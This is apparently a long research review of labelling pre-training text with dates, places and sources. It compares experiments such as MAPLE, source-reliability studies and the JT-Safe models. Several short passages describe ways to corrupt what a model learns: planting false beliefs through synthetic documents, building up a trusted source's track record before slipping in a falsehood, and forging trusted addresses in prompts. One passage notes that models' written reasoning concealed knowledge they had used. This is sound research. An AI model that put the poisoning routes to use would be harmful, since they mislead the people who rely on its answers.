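Training with labels helped at both model sizes, but naming the country in the prompt and using a larger model helped much more. For the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, putting the country in the prompt raised the rate from zero to 21.4%. Moving from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters added 15 points without labels and 16 with them. The gain from labels grew with model size in percentage points, as *MAPLE* emphasises, but it fell from 29% to 13% as a proportion of the ordinary model's rate.

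The effect of size is less certain than it appears in the table, because the smaller and larger models received different prompts. The prompt for the smaller models used "lk" as Sri Lanka's country label, though it also gave the country's full name. The prompt for the larger models used the full name as the label and included an instruction to answer for that country and "not a different country". Some of the 15 points may come from this clearer wording.

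The gain from labels is uncertain for other reasons. The team trained each model only once, so a difference of two or three points might partly reflect chance in training. The prompts also began with an address, a country and a continent, a format that only the models with labels had been trained on. The measure also doesn't subtract switches in the wrong direction. A model that chose between the two answers at random each time would switch correctly in 25% of pairs. Real models are much more consistent, but changing the prompt will still produce some correct switches by chance. A stricter measure requires the model to pick the right answer out of four for both countries. The labelled models did this on 1.9% of pairs at 1 billion parameters and 8.8% at 3 billion.

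The team also tested several models from other developers, made without this kind of training, with the country in the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B, a base model of about the same size, switched correctly on 25.3% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for the labelled model in that comparison. Qwen2.5 was trained on far more text, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that a model can switch this often without this kind of training. Newer models weren't always better. Qwen3.5-4B switched correctly on only 3.6% of pairs, while Gemma-4-E4B scored 2.3% as a base model and 23.2% as an assistant. Such large differences between capable models suggest that scores depend heavily on how a model responds to the test's format.

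Labels had a clearer effect on the prediction of news text. The team trained another pair of 1-billion-parameter models with a different network design and measured their perplexity on the words of new articles:

| Training | Test articles with labels | Test articles without labels |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Without labels | 9.85 | 9.97 |

Adding labels to the test articles barely helped the model trained without them, so in this case training with labels mattered more than supplying them later. But the model trained with labels did worse than the one trained without them when the articles had no labels. *MAPLE*'s training had no cooldown, which the Princeton team had used to prevent this kind of drop in performance.

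### The address carries most of the information

The MAPLE team also trained 1-billion-parameter models with only some of the labels. The web address alone lowered perplexity nearly as much as all three labels together. The country or continent alone helped less, and adding either to the address changed little. Fan and colleagues had similarly found that only detailed labels speed up training.

A web address often reveals the country. About 43% of the addresses in the training data contain a country code, usually in an ending such as ".uk" or ".lk". The rest can still identify a newspaper or station, which can narrow the location further than the country. KLYQ, for example, points to Montana rather than just the United States.

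The team also used probes to identify each article's country from the models' activations. The probe was correct for 89.5% of articles with the model trained with addresses, and for 52.0% with the ordinary model. But the first probe read the activations at the end of the address and the second at the end of the headline, so the first may partly have been reading the country code. The second figure also means that a headline alone is often enough to identify the country.

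Labels did not compensate for missing text. Leaving out all the articles from one continent raised perplexity on that continent's news, whether or not the model had labels. Adding "Kenya" to a prompt can't supply Kenyan facts that were absent from the model's training text.

### What a date in the prompt can't repair

For most questions, the easiest fix is to state the date and place in the prompt, which developers can do automatically and without retraining the model. Zhao and colleagues' result and the ordinary models in *MAPLE* show that this often helps, but it works less well when the date should affect the answer indirectly.

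*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) instructed three models, including GPT-4o, to answer as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. The models correctly changed their answers to about 82.5% of questions about facts that had directly changed, such as who was president, but to only 19.2% of questions about the consequences of later events. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 had not yet happened. On these questions, models trained to reason before answering scored higher, with about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for OpenAI's o3. The paper suggests that missing timestamps in pre-training data may contribute to the failures, but doesn't test this.

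Better instructions also help a model keep to a cutoff date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the cutoff date and then recall a relevant fact with its year. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on 900 historical events that it could date correctly, all from the thirteenth century onwards. When the cutoff was in or before the year of the event, the model correctly treated the event as unknown in 72% of cases with a plain instruction and 90% with the two extra steps. In the remaining cases, it had the right date for the event and the right cutoff but failed to combine them.

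Forecasting is a harder test, because knowledge of the outcome can influence a prediction without appearing in the explanation. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to predict events that had happened before their training data ended, and told them to use only what was known at the start of 2023. The researchers compared these predictions with the models' forecasts of events after the training data ended. The instruction removed 48% of the advantage the models got from knowing the outcomes. It worked well for business questions and badly for politics, perhaps because political events such as elections get so much coverage. The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned anything from after the start of 2023, so a reader checking it would have missed the problem.

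These tests require more than keeping facts apart. To name the president in 2018, a model only has to select the right fact, but to forecast as if it were 2018, it has to ignore everything it has learned about later years. Date labels in training wouldn't remove that later knowledge from a single network. Using a separate expert for each period would remove it, but with the loss of general ability that Faro and colleagues measured.

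A model can answer a question correctly and still get the dates wrong. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked the dates that models gave in their explanations. In one example, a model correctly named the king of Sweden but gave the wrong date for the start of his reign. Across their experiments, which used models from GPT-4o's generation or earlier, an average of 21.7% of correct answers came with errors like this.

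The strongest reason to label training documents with dates and places is that a prompt can select a fact by its year or country only if the model connected the two during training. Suppose the only page that mentions a town's mayor opening a bridge is undated. A model could learn from that page that the bridge opened, but not when, so putting "2016" in a prompt wouldn't help.

The experiments so far have mostly used facts that don't depend on labels in this way. Zhao and colleagues' answers come from Wikipedia tables that list the years, and many news articles name a country alongside its census office or school system. A better test would repeat *MAPLE*'s comparison using publication dates, as the paper proposes, and ask about facts that appear only in undated text.

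## Can labels teach a model which sources to trust?

Dates and places can't settle every disagreement, because two pages about the same town in the same year may conflict simply because one is wrong. Suppose that 70% of the pages about a barbecue class give its price as $35 and 30% give it as $45. If p is the probability that a model assigns to $35, its average loss on the price is

−0.7 · log p − 0.3 · log(1 − p)

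which is lowest when p is 0.7. The real price doesn't appear in the formula, so training would have the same result if the 30% were right. Each example raises the model's score for the token that actually came next, in proportion to one minus the probability the model had given it. A surprising falsehood therefore changes the model more than a truth it already predicts well.

To give the false price less weight, a model needs to know where each claim comes from and needs evidence that one source is more reliable than another. A web address can identify the source, but the evidence of reliability has to come from other training text or from somebody's judgement. Here, a model trusts a source if claims from that source affect the model's later answers more than conflicting claims do.

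Errors are often inconsistent with one another, which puts them at a disadvantage in ordinary training. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the errors that could have been generated for that problem. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share was about 49%, so the model did not favor the correct solution.

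One false rule of a different design left the correct solution with 56%, so consistency doesn't always protect an error. The models were also small and trained on simple mathematics. But a rumour that many sites repeat in the same form is more like a consistent rule than a set of random mistakes, so a model may need some other signal to discount it.

### A marker for useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a marker helps a model learn from the more useful part of its data. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies, which gave details such as date of birth, university and employer. One-eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest came from "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool so large (100 million people) that most of them never appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li then estimated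 how much information from the useful biographies each model had stored per parameter.

| Training data | Times each useful fact came up | Useful information stored, compared with no junk |
|---|---|---|
| Junk, no marker | 100 | About one-twentieth |
| Junk, marker before useful text | 100 | About half |
| Junk, no marker | 300 | About one-third |
| Junk, marker before useful text | 300 | About the same |
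| Junk about only 1,000 people, no marker | 100 | About the same |

The baseline in every row is a model trained without junk and exposed to each useful fact 100 times. The marker was a single token with no prior meaning, so the model had to learn from the data that the text after it was worth storing.

However, the junk differed from the useful text only in how rarely its facts were repeated, not in being false. The experiment shows that a marker can direct a model's limited capacity towards facts that recur, but not that it can protect the model from errors, since popular myths recur too. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting domain names before all training documents, and expect models to learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge. But they tested one marker shared by all the useful text, which is a much clearer signal than thousands of domain names for sites of mixed quality. When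 the Princeton team tried domain names on real web pages, the gain was about one point.

### Learning from a marker's record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that included false claims. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

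1. The model trained on definitions, which stated whom each alias stood for, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with one string always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, which began with the same two strings, but without any questions or answers.

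The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model answered better when the definition had begun with the reliable string, although nothing in the second stage showed which definitions were right. The sources' records in the first stage had therefore affected how much the model learned from each. The difference was small but persisted over 20 repetitions. It became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

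The model probably doesn't look up a claim's source when it answers. Probes of its activations during questions about an alias failed to recover which string had come before the definition. The difference seems to arise when the model learns the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, after the first stage, training on a reliably marked definition would change the model in a direction closer to that of training on the matching answers than an unreliably marked one would. If this is the whole explanation, the model could learn less from a bad source and still be unable to report which of its beliefs came from it.

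One result doesn't fit. When the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a new, third string than on those with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, though the model did better on definitions with the reliable string when they combined the two stages.

In training, a source's track record depends on how well it agrees with other text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on conflicting biographies of invented people. When a newspaper-style version conflicted with a novel-style version, the model favoured the newspaper-style version's facts 63.9% of the time. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text 59.5% of the time.

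The team then attributed biographies to made-up newspapers from two groups. For some people, they added biographies with no named source, which supported one group nine times as often as the other. The model came to favour that group's claims even about people who had no additional biographies. When the added biographies supported both groups equally, it had almost no preference. Adding biographies also changed the model's preference for newspaper style over novels. Equal support removed that preference, and nine times as much support for the novels reversed it. However, agreement with the majority is a reasonable sign of reliability only when the majority is right.

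Names of respectable people and institutions seem to matter much less. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of several false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model adopted the claims to the same extent whether the documents were rewritten to refer to well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

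These documents all supported the same claim, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if reputable and disreputable sources disagreed. Slocum and colleagues also began each document with the same marker, which they used together with ordinary web text to keep the model from mentioning the claim in answers to unrelated questions. The model still repeated the claim when asked about it, so marking a document doesn't confine what the model learns from it.

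### Naming the source

If a model could cite the document a fact came from, its users could judge the source themselves. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to train a 1.1-billion-parameter model to do this. They gave it 100,000 synthetic documents, each with an identifier made from the surnames in that document, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and give the right identifier after each answer, and tested it with questions about the other half.

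The result depended on the identifier's position. The model largely failed to cite the right document when the identifier appeared once, at the beginning or the end. When it came after every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, the figure was 39.8%. Repeating the identifiers added about 80% to the number of training tokens. Placing the identifier only at the end, which adds fewer tokens, also gave reasonable results if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

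The Princeton team's masked addresses therefore wouldn't teach a model to cite, because the model learned to predict text from its source but not to identify the source of a fact. Putting an identifier at the beginning also made Khalifa and colleagues' model worse at answering questions. They suspect that it had come to rely on having an identifier, as the Princeton model without a cooldown seems to have come to rely on having an address.

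*Cite Pretrain* (2025), a later project, compared several kinds of identifier and suggests that a document's own title is easy to memorise because it condenses the content and resembles ordinary text. But memorising titles is only part of the task. In Khalifa and colleagues' data, each fact appeared in only one document, whereas many web pages may support or contradict the same claim. A model can also cite a document correctly when what the document says is false.

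### Asking for the good label

Developers can instead judge the text themselves and train the model on their labels. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used automatic tools to score each sentence of training text, or each line if the text was computer code. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line and trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. When they used a model, they started its output with the "good" marker.

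Text written by the model trained with markers had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. Deleting the worst documents also worked, but on two of the three tasks it considerably reduced the model's general ability. With markers, the model could still learn from the bad text without imitating it. Using markers from the start worked better than introducing them halfway through; for personal information, the scores for unwanted output were 0.0013 and 0.0018 respectively.

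The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code. Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the things a model shouldn't imitate, but none of their labels measured truth. A classifier can recognise an insult from the sentence alone, but it can't tell whether "The class costs $45" is true without other information.

Later work has mostly applied this approach to safety. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes inserting copies of a warning marker at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of their length. As the finished model writes, a search procedure steers it away from continuations likely to produce the marker. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models were hardest to provoke into harmful answers when such measures began partway through pre-training, but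 that with the search procedure, starting at the beginning was best. These labels also concern harm rather than accuracy, and the source labels in *Step 3.5 Flash* don't rate reliability.

### Who decides what is credible?

Every credibility label reflects someone's judgement. The quality scores in Fan and colleagues' experiments came from a classifier trained on 450,000 web samples that Llama 3 had rated from 0 to 5 for educational value. A high score therefore means the classifier predicts that Llama 3 would rate the page as educational. An accurate notice about a barbecue class would presumably score badly. Feng and colleagues also propose labelling documents for credibility, which is harder to judge than educational value.

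Labelling text with only its source avoids explicitly rating its reliability, but models still form preferences among sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports that, in tests of 12 models, preferences for particular sources sometimes outweighed the content, even when the prompt told the model to avoid such preferences. These preferences helped to explain why the models' news recommendations leaned left.

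Both experiments supplied the sources in the prompt, so they don't show how the preferences arose. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for media literacy, argues that models trained without metadata have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. It suggests training with web addresses as a possible remedy.

Even with reliable labels, a model would have to weigh a source's reputation against the number of sources that disagree with it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each source is right with probability r, independently of the others. By Bayes' theorem, each source multiplies the odds of its answer by

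r / (1 − r)

When a source that is right 95% of the time supports a claim, it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 19. Three independent sources that are each right 70% of the time multiply the odds by about 12.7, and four by about 29.6. Four such sources should therefore outweigh the one better source, but four copies of the same post should count only once. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference. Web addresses wouldn't solve this problem, because copies of a text can appear at different addresses, as the barbecue notice did.

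A model can also rely too heavily on a source that is usually right. In one version of the alias experiment, the reliable string's definitions were right 95% of the time and the unreliable string's were wrong 95% of the time. The model relied more on the reliable string's few false definitions than on the unreliable string's few true ones, even though the training answers contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones. This gives someone who wants to plant a falsehood a reason to build up a good record first. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread material whose support seems consistent, such as conspiracy theories, could mislead a model in a similar way, even if nobody intends it.

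Labels are easier to forge when the model is in use than during training. A crawler records the address it fetched a page from, but anyone can type a trusted address into a prompt, and the Princeton model responded even to invented ones. A separate channel for labels, like the one in MANCELLE-3B, prevents such forgery. The channel doesn't help if someone publishes a false claim on a trusted site before the crawler arrives, because the label will be genuine.

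A model may also learn how a trusted source writes without learning to be as accurate. Nearly all the tokens in an article reflect its subject and style, and only a few state a disputed fact, so most of what a source label helps the model predict is unrelated to accuracy. Li and colleagues found that models preferred invented facts written in newspaper style, which suggests that a model could favor a false claim because it is written like a news report.

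A fair test has to separate how reliable a source is from how persuasively it is written. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of ways to correct models without retraining them, proposes varying the dates and sources of conflicting passages while keeping the possible answers the same. Researchers would count how often a model changes its answer rightly and how often wrongly. A similar test for pre-training could compare a model trained on conflicting documents labeled with their correct addresses to one trained on the same documents with the addresses shuffled. If source labels teach reliability, the model trained with correct addresses should reject more false claims without rejecting more true ones.

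## What happened when a large model was trained on text with fuller context?

Most experiments with labels have used models with no more than a few billion parameters, and StepFun published no comparison for the much larger model in *Step 3.5 Flash*. Feng and colleagues, who used many more labels, published one in October 2025. They compared JT-Safe-35B, a model with 35.4 billion parameters trained partly on documents labelled with their circumstances, with a version trained without those labels.

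### What the labels record

Feng and colleagues call the labelled text "Data with World Context", or DWC. Its labels fall into six groups. The barbecue notice wasn't one of their examples, but with labels of this kind it might look like this:

| Group | Label for the notice | Could a reader get it from the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and author | September 2016; Missoula, Montana; author unknown | Only the town and the day |
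| Subject | Food / Cooking classes | Yes |
| Source and its standing | KLYQ, a local radio station | No |
| Dialogue type | Not a dialogue | Yes |
| Audience, sentiment and difficulty | Adult beginners; positive; no step-by-step reasoning needed | Yes |
| Safety | No risk found | Yes |

Feng and colleagues give a reason for each group. A model that is told the standing of its sources could learn to treat a preprint more cautiously than an article in a good journal. A label such as "customer service" indicates the tone a dialogue calls for, and a difficulty label can mark a mathematics problem that needs step-by-step reasoning. They also expect a subject label to activate the relevant parts of the network in advance, but they report no probes or interventions to test this.

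A model could write most of these labels from the text alone, and Feng and colleagues used models to judge a document's audience and safety. They don't explain how they obtained dates, places and authors, or who rated the standing of journals and websites.

It is now practical to have models label documents on a very large scale. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) presents models with at most 4 billion parameters that label 18 properties of a document, including its audience, purpose, safety and geographic relevance. The team has released labels for more than three billion documents. They evaluated the models by comparing their labels with those of a large commercial model, not with a record of why somebody wrote each page.

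Labels based only on the text, like the topics that a language model wrote for the Princeton experiments, can't restore circumstances that the text doesn't reveal. A labelling model also has knowledge from its own training, so it might add "Montana" to a page that mentions only Missoula, or label a problem as harder than it looks. A model that trains on such labels could well improve, but it would be learning from another model's judgement rather than from the document's actual circumstances.

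### What did the comparison model train on?

Pre-training had three stages, and the labels came in during the second.

| Stage | Tokens | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 trillion | General text, in windows of 4,096 tokens |
| 2 | 1.5 trillion | Labelled documents, with less general text and more code, mathematics and science |
| 3 | 200 billion | Longer windows, of up to 32,768 tokens |

The second stage added labels, but it also included more mathematics and code. If the comparison model, JT-35B-Base, continued training on the first stage's mixture, this change in subject matter could explain much of the difference between the two models. Feng and colleagues are not very clear about what JT-35B-Base was trained on.

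Their most specific statement, which accompanies a graph of the training loss, is that they kept the "knowledge-enhanced data" the same and "replaced only the data containing DWC with data without DWC". This would rule out a change in the mixture of subjects. It also implies that only part of the 1.5 trillion tokens had labels, although the abstract describes all of them as DWC tokens. But they don't say whether the replacement was the same documents with the labels removed or different documents, which might just have been worse.

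They also don't say outright that JT-35B-Base is the model from that graph. Their list of models describes it only as a base model that has gone through large-scale pre-training. It probably is the same one, since they give its training total as 6.2 trillion tokens, which matches the three stages combined. The second stage also introduced "safety annotation data", and it's unclear whether JT-35B-Base received any of that in another form. If it didn't, the labelled model's better safety scores could come from training on more safety material.

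Even with identical documents, researchers would have to choose how much text to give each model, because labels use up tokens. Sixty tokens of labels would be about a quarter of the labelled barbecue notice. If both models trained on the same number of tokens, the one without labels would have trained on more document text, putting the labelled model at a slight disadvantage.

### Why the lower loss proves little

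Feng and colleagues report that the training loss was significantly lower with context, and they take this as a sign that context makes the model less uncertain. Some of the drop may be an effect of averaging. They don't mention masking the labels, and labels in a fixed format are easy to predict. If a document has n tokens of text with an average loss of L, and k tokens of labels with an average loss of M, the overall average is

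(n · L + k · M) / (n + k)

For example, adding 50 tokens of labels with a loss of 0.5 to 500 tokens of text with a loss of 2.0 would lower the average loss by 7%, to 1.86, even though the model predicts the text no better.

Masking would remove this effect but not the larger problem that labels reveal some of the content. A model that has just received "Food / Cooking classes" will assign a higher probability to the word "barbecue". In Higuchi and colleagues' experiments with artificial grammars, training with labels greatly lowered the loss when the test strings also had labels, but not when the strings lacked labels, as users' questions normally do. Fan and colleagues found no clear relation between training loss and test scores in their experiments on real web pages.

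### The scores

Feng and colleagues tested both base models on 15 benchmarks. The model trained with context did better on twelve, worse on two and the same on one. These are the most informative results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 77.4 | 80.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version with more answer options | 54.1 | 49.8 |
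| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 37.4 | 41.9 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 35.6 | 51.8 |
| AIME-2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 54.3 | 65.0 |
| Flames | Safe answers to hostile prompts in Chinese | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | 84.3 | 84.2 |
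| ChineseSimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 29.1 | 29.7 |

The largest gains are in mathematics and in following instructions, which have little to do with knowing when, where or by whom a document was written. The difficulty labels might have helped with mathematics, and so might the extra mathematics in the second stage, if JT-35B-Base didn't get the same amount. The science gain is smaller than it looks, because it amounts to nine more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond.

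Feng and colleagues used ChineseSimpleQA to measure factual accuracy and made-up answers, so the score should rise if context makes a model more certain of the facts. It rose by 0.6 points, or about 18 of the test's 3,000 questions, which could easily be chance. The test's creators looked for questions whose answers don't change over time, so dates had little opportunity to help. A test about facts that change, such as Feng and colleagues' own example of the "incumbent president", would have suited the argument better, but they didn't use one.

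MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the fall in its score is too large to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. Feng and colleagues don't discuss the fall. They claim that context improved the base model overall, but they base this on an average of eight benchmarks that doesn't include MMLU-Pro. The score may have fallen because the model had come to rely on labels that the test didn't supply, as happened when Gao and colleagues trained a model without a cooldown. Feng and colleagues don't mention a cooldown. But their model had trained on 4.5 trillion tokens before the labelled stage, so it had far more training without labels than Gao and colleagues' model did.

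Feng and colleagues added all the labels at once, so their results don't show which ones mattered. One label can cancel the benefit of another, as Fan and colleagues found when they combined labels. Some of the labels in JT-Safe may have been useless or harmful, and the scores would not reveal it.

### After post-training

The two models differ more on factual questions after post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. On ChineseSimpleQA, the gap grew from 0.6 points to 10.5, with the model trained without context scoring 59.3 after post-training and the one trained with context scoring 69.8. Feng and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that builds on what the model had learned from the labels.

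This could be true, and it would be important, because neither the Princeton team nor the Swiss team studied how labels affect later training. But it depends on both models having had the same post-training, and Feng and colleagues describe JT-Safe-35B as the version that combines all their improvements. In one part of its reinforcement learning, a retrieval system traced the model's factual claims to the training data and rewarded answers that reliable documents supported. If only JT-Safe-35B received this reward, that alone might explain the gain. The labels could also have helped by identifying reliable documents, which would have made the reward more accurate even if the base model had learned nothing from them.

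The results after post-training also make the base models' scores harder to interpret. Post-training doubled the ChineseSimpleQA score of the model without context, but it is unlikely to have added that many new facts. The base model had probably learned many of the answers already but didn't give them in the right form, so the 0.6-point difference is weak evidence that context had no effect on the model's knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, the model with context scored lower before post-training but higher afterward, 65.1 to 60.1. Its earlier deficit may also have had more to do with the form of its answers than with lost knowledge. The 16-point gap on MATH-500 shrank to less than 5 points.

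In their abstract, Feng and colleagues report a different gain, an average improvement of 1.79% in safety and trustworthiness over a Qwen model "of a similar scale", Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. JT-Safe-35B scored 1.70 points higher on safety and 1.88 points higher on ChineseSimpleQA, for a mean of 1.79. The two companies used different data, training methods and designs. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, while JT-Safe-35B uses all 35.4 billion. A larger Qwen3 model scored 81.1 on ChineseSimpleQA, well above JT-Safe-35B's 69.8. None of these score differences can show what context contributes.

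### JT-Safe-V2

The same team presented a successor in May 2026. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *JT-Safe-V2*, divide the labels into three layers. The factual layer covers names, dates, places, subject and source. The logical layer records how the statements in a text are connected, for example by cause, condition or order in time. The cognitive layer covers the purpose of reading the text, what a reader can learn from it, the values it expresses and its intended audience. Each document is stored as a record with a "text" field and a "meta" field. For the barbecue notice, the record might look like this, though the contents of "meta" are only an illustration:

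```
{
  "text": "Beginners BBQ Class Taking Place in Missoula! ...",
  "meta": {
    "factual": "Missoula, Montana; September 2016; KLYQ; cooking",
    "logical": "the class costs $35, so attending requires payment",
    "cognitive": "helps readers decide whether to sign up; for beginners"
  }
}
```

For texts that are dense with knowledge, the team also breaks long documents into lists of separate statements.

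Feng and colleagues describe the new labels as a move from a document's external attributes to its internal structure. But the original argument was about the external attributes. The logical layer spells out reasoning that is already in the text and contains nothing about the circumstances in which the text was written. If the layer helps, it helps for the same reason that a worked solution helps a student.

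The JT-Safe-V2 report is clearer than the first about how the model trains on the labels. The labels come before the text, between special markers, and the loss excludes them, as in the Princeton method. Feng and colleagues again mention no cooldown. They also changed other parts of pre-training. For example, they now hold the learning rate constant and average saved versions of the model afterwards. Comparing JT-Safe-V2 with its predecessor therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of the new labels either.

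### Context that the model doesn't use

Feng and colleagues found a problem with the labelled data. They write that when a user gives a short instruction, the model often fails to bring up the relevant background by itself and performs worse as a result. This fits what Higuchi and colleagues found with short prompts. Feng and colleagues don't report how often the failure occurs or whether it also occurs in a model trained without labels.

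Their remedy is a prefix in the system prompt that asks for careful, professional and safe answers. They fine-tuned the model on prompts with this prefix, paired with answers that a stronger model wrote and that passed a quality and safety filter. The prefix is included by default when people use the model.

The prefix contains no date, place or source, so it is more like the "good" marker that Korbak and colleagues put before acceptable text than like document context. It may prompt the model to use what it learned from labelled documents, as Feng and colleagues believe, but fine-tuning any model on carefully selected answers would probably improve its answers. To show that the prefix activates knowledge from the labels, Feng and colleagues would have to give the same fine-tuning to a model that had never trained on labels.

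### Does any result isolate the context?

Most of the evaluation compares JT-Safe-V2-35B with other companies' models. It has the best or joint-best score on 12 of 21 safety and trustworthiness benchmarks. Its largest lead is on ChineseSafetyQA, where it scores 97.8 and the next best model scores 88.7. Feng and colleagues think the factual and cognitive labels are the likely reason for this lead. They also say it has the highest score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, but their table gives it 81.57 and Qwen3-235B 81.88.

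The paper compares JT-Safe-V2-35B's general ability with that of the best models of equivalent size, which it doesn't name. Some of the comparison models' scores are suspiciously low. On GaokaoBench, which uses questions from China's university entrance exam, the comparison model scored 27.8 and JT-Safe-V2-35B scored 92.3. A gap that large suggests that the test was run or marked differently for the two models. Comparisons between finished models from different companies also can't separate the effect of the labels from the effects of everything else that went into the models.

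Only one experiment isolates context in pre-training. Feng and colleagues took a saved copy of the model that was already well trained and continued its training with and without the labels. The version with labels did better throughout on MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU, another set of Chinese exam questions. They plot the scores as curves but don't state them in the text. They also don't say how many times they ran the comparison, whether both versions were trained on the same amount of text, or whether the test questions came with labels.

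This is still the best evidence in either report that labels help a large model to learn. The advantage appeared early and lasted, so it probably didn't come from a lucky final checkpoint. However, all three benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, so the experiment can't show that labels made the model more factually reliable. It also used only one starting checkpoint, which isn't enough to support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that developers can add labels "at arbitrary stages".

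A second experiment isolates the labels in fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their own model and three Qwen models with and without them, and state that nothing else differed. The table shows how many points the labels added or removed:

| Model | Chinese-SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT-Safe-V2-35B | +2.53 | +4.94 | +0.34 | +0.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.60 | −0.26 | −1.54 | −2.19 |
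| Qwen3-32B | +0.74 | +1.26 | +0.50 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.20 | +1.39 | +1.39 | −0.09 |

This time, factual accuracy improved. JT-Safe-V2-35B answered about 40 more of the roughly 800 TruthfulQA questions correctly, but its gains on the two exams were tiny. Feng and colleagues conclude that the three-layer scheme is "both effective and necessary", but they never removed a layer, so the experiment can't show that all three are necessary. They also don't say what the labels contained in these tests. If the labels included the prefix that asks for careful answers, that instruction could have made the model less likely to repeat misconceptions.

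Adding labels in fine-tuning raised the average score of JT-Safe-V2-35B by 2.0 points and those of the two smaller Qwen models by 0.6 and 0.7, but lowered that of the largest Qwen model by 0.8. This is the pattern one would expect if a model has to see labels in pre-training before it can benefit from them later. But the Qwen models differ from JT-Safe-V2-35B in many other ways, and their scores left different amounts of room for improvement. Without labels, Qwen3-235B already scored 82.0 on Chinese-SimpleQA, compared with 47.9 for JT-Safe-V2-35B. The continued pre-training experiment had produced two versions of the same model, one trained with labels and one without. Feng and colleagues could have made a much closer comparison by fine-tuning each version both with and without labels.

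## What else could connect training text to the world?

Besides labelling documents, developers can restore what text extraction removed by putting documents back beside the ones they refer to, keeping a page's markup, or training on its pictures. They can also add things that no page contains by having a model learn from actions and their results.

### Links between documents

A hyperlink records that a writer thought one page helped to explain another, but text extraction removes the link's target. In *LinkBERT*, Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang (2022) tested whether a model learns more when it sees linked pages together. In their example, the Wikipedia article on the Tidal Basin, a reservoir in Washington, D.C., links to the article on the National Cherry Blossom Festival. Only the festival article explains that the event celebrates a gift of Japanese cherry trees. A model that receives both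 articles in one context window can connect the trees with the basin.

The team used BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in blanked-out words. Each training example from Wikipedia joined two passages. The second passage was equally likely to continue the first, come from a random article, or come from an article that the first one linked to. The model filled in the blanks and predicted how the passages were related.

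To test whether the links themselves mattered, the team trained versions of their smallest model, with 4.4 million parameters, on "linked" passages chosen in other ways. The scores are F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Where the "linked" passage came from | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hyperlinked article | 54.6 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| An article with similar words | 50.0 | 48.2 | 57.6 |
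| A random article | 49.8 | 43.4 | 56.6 |

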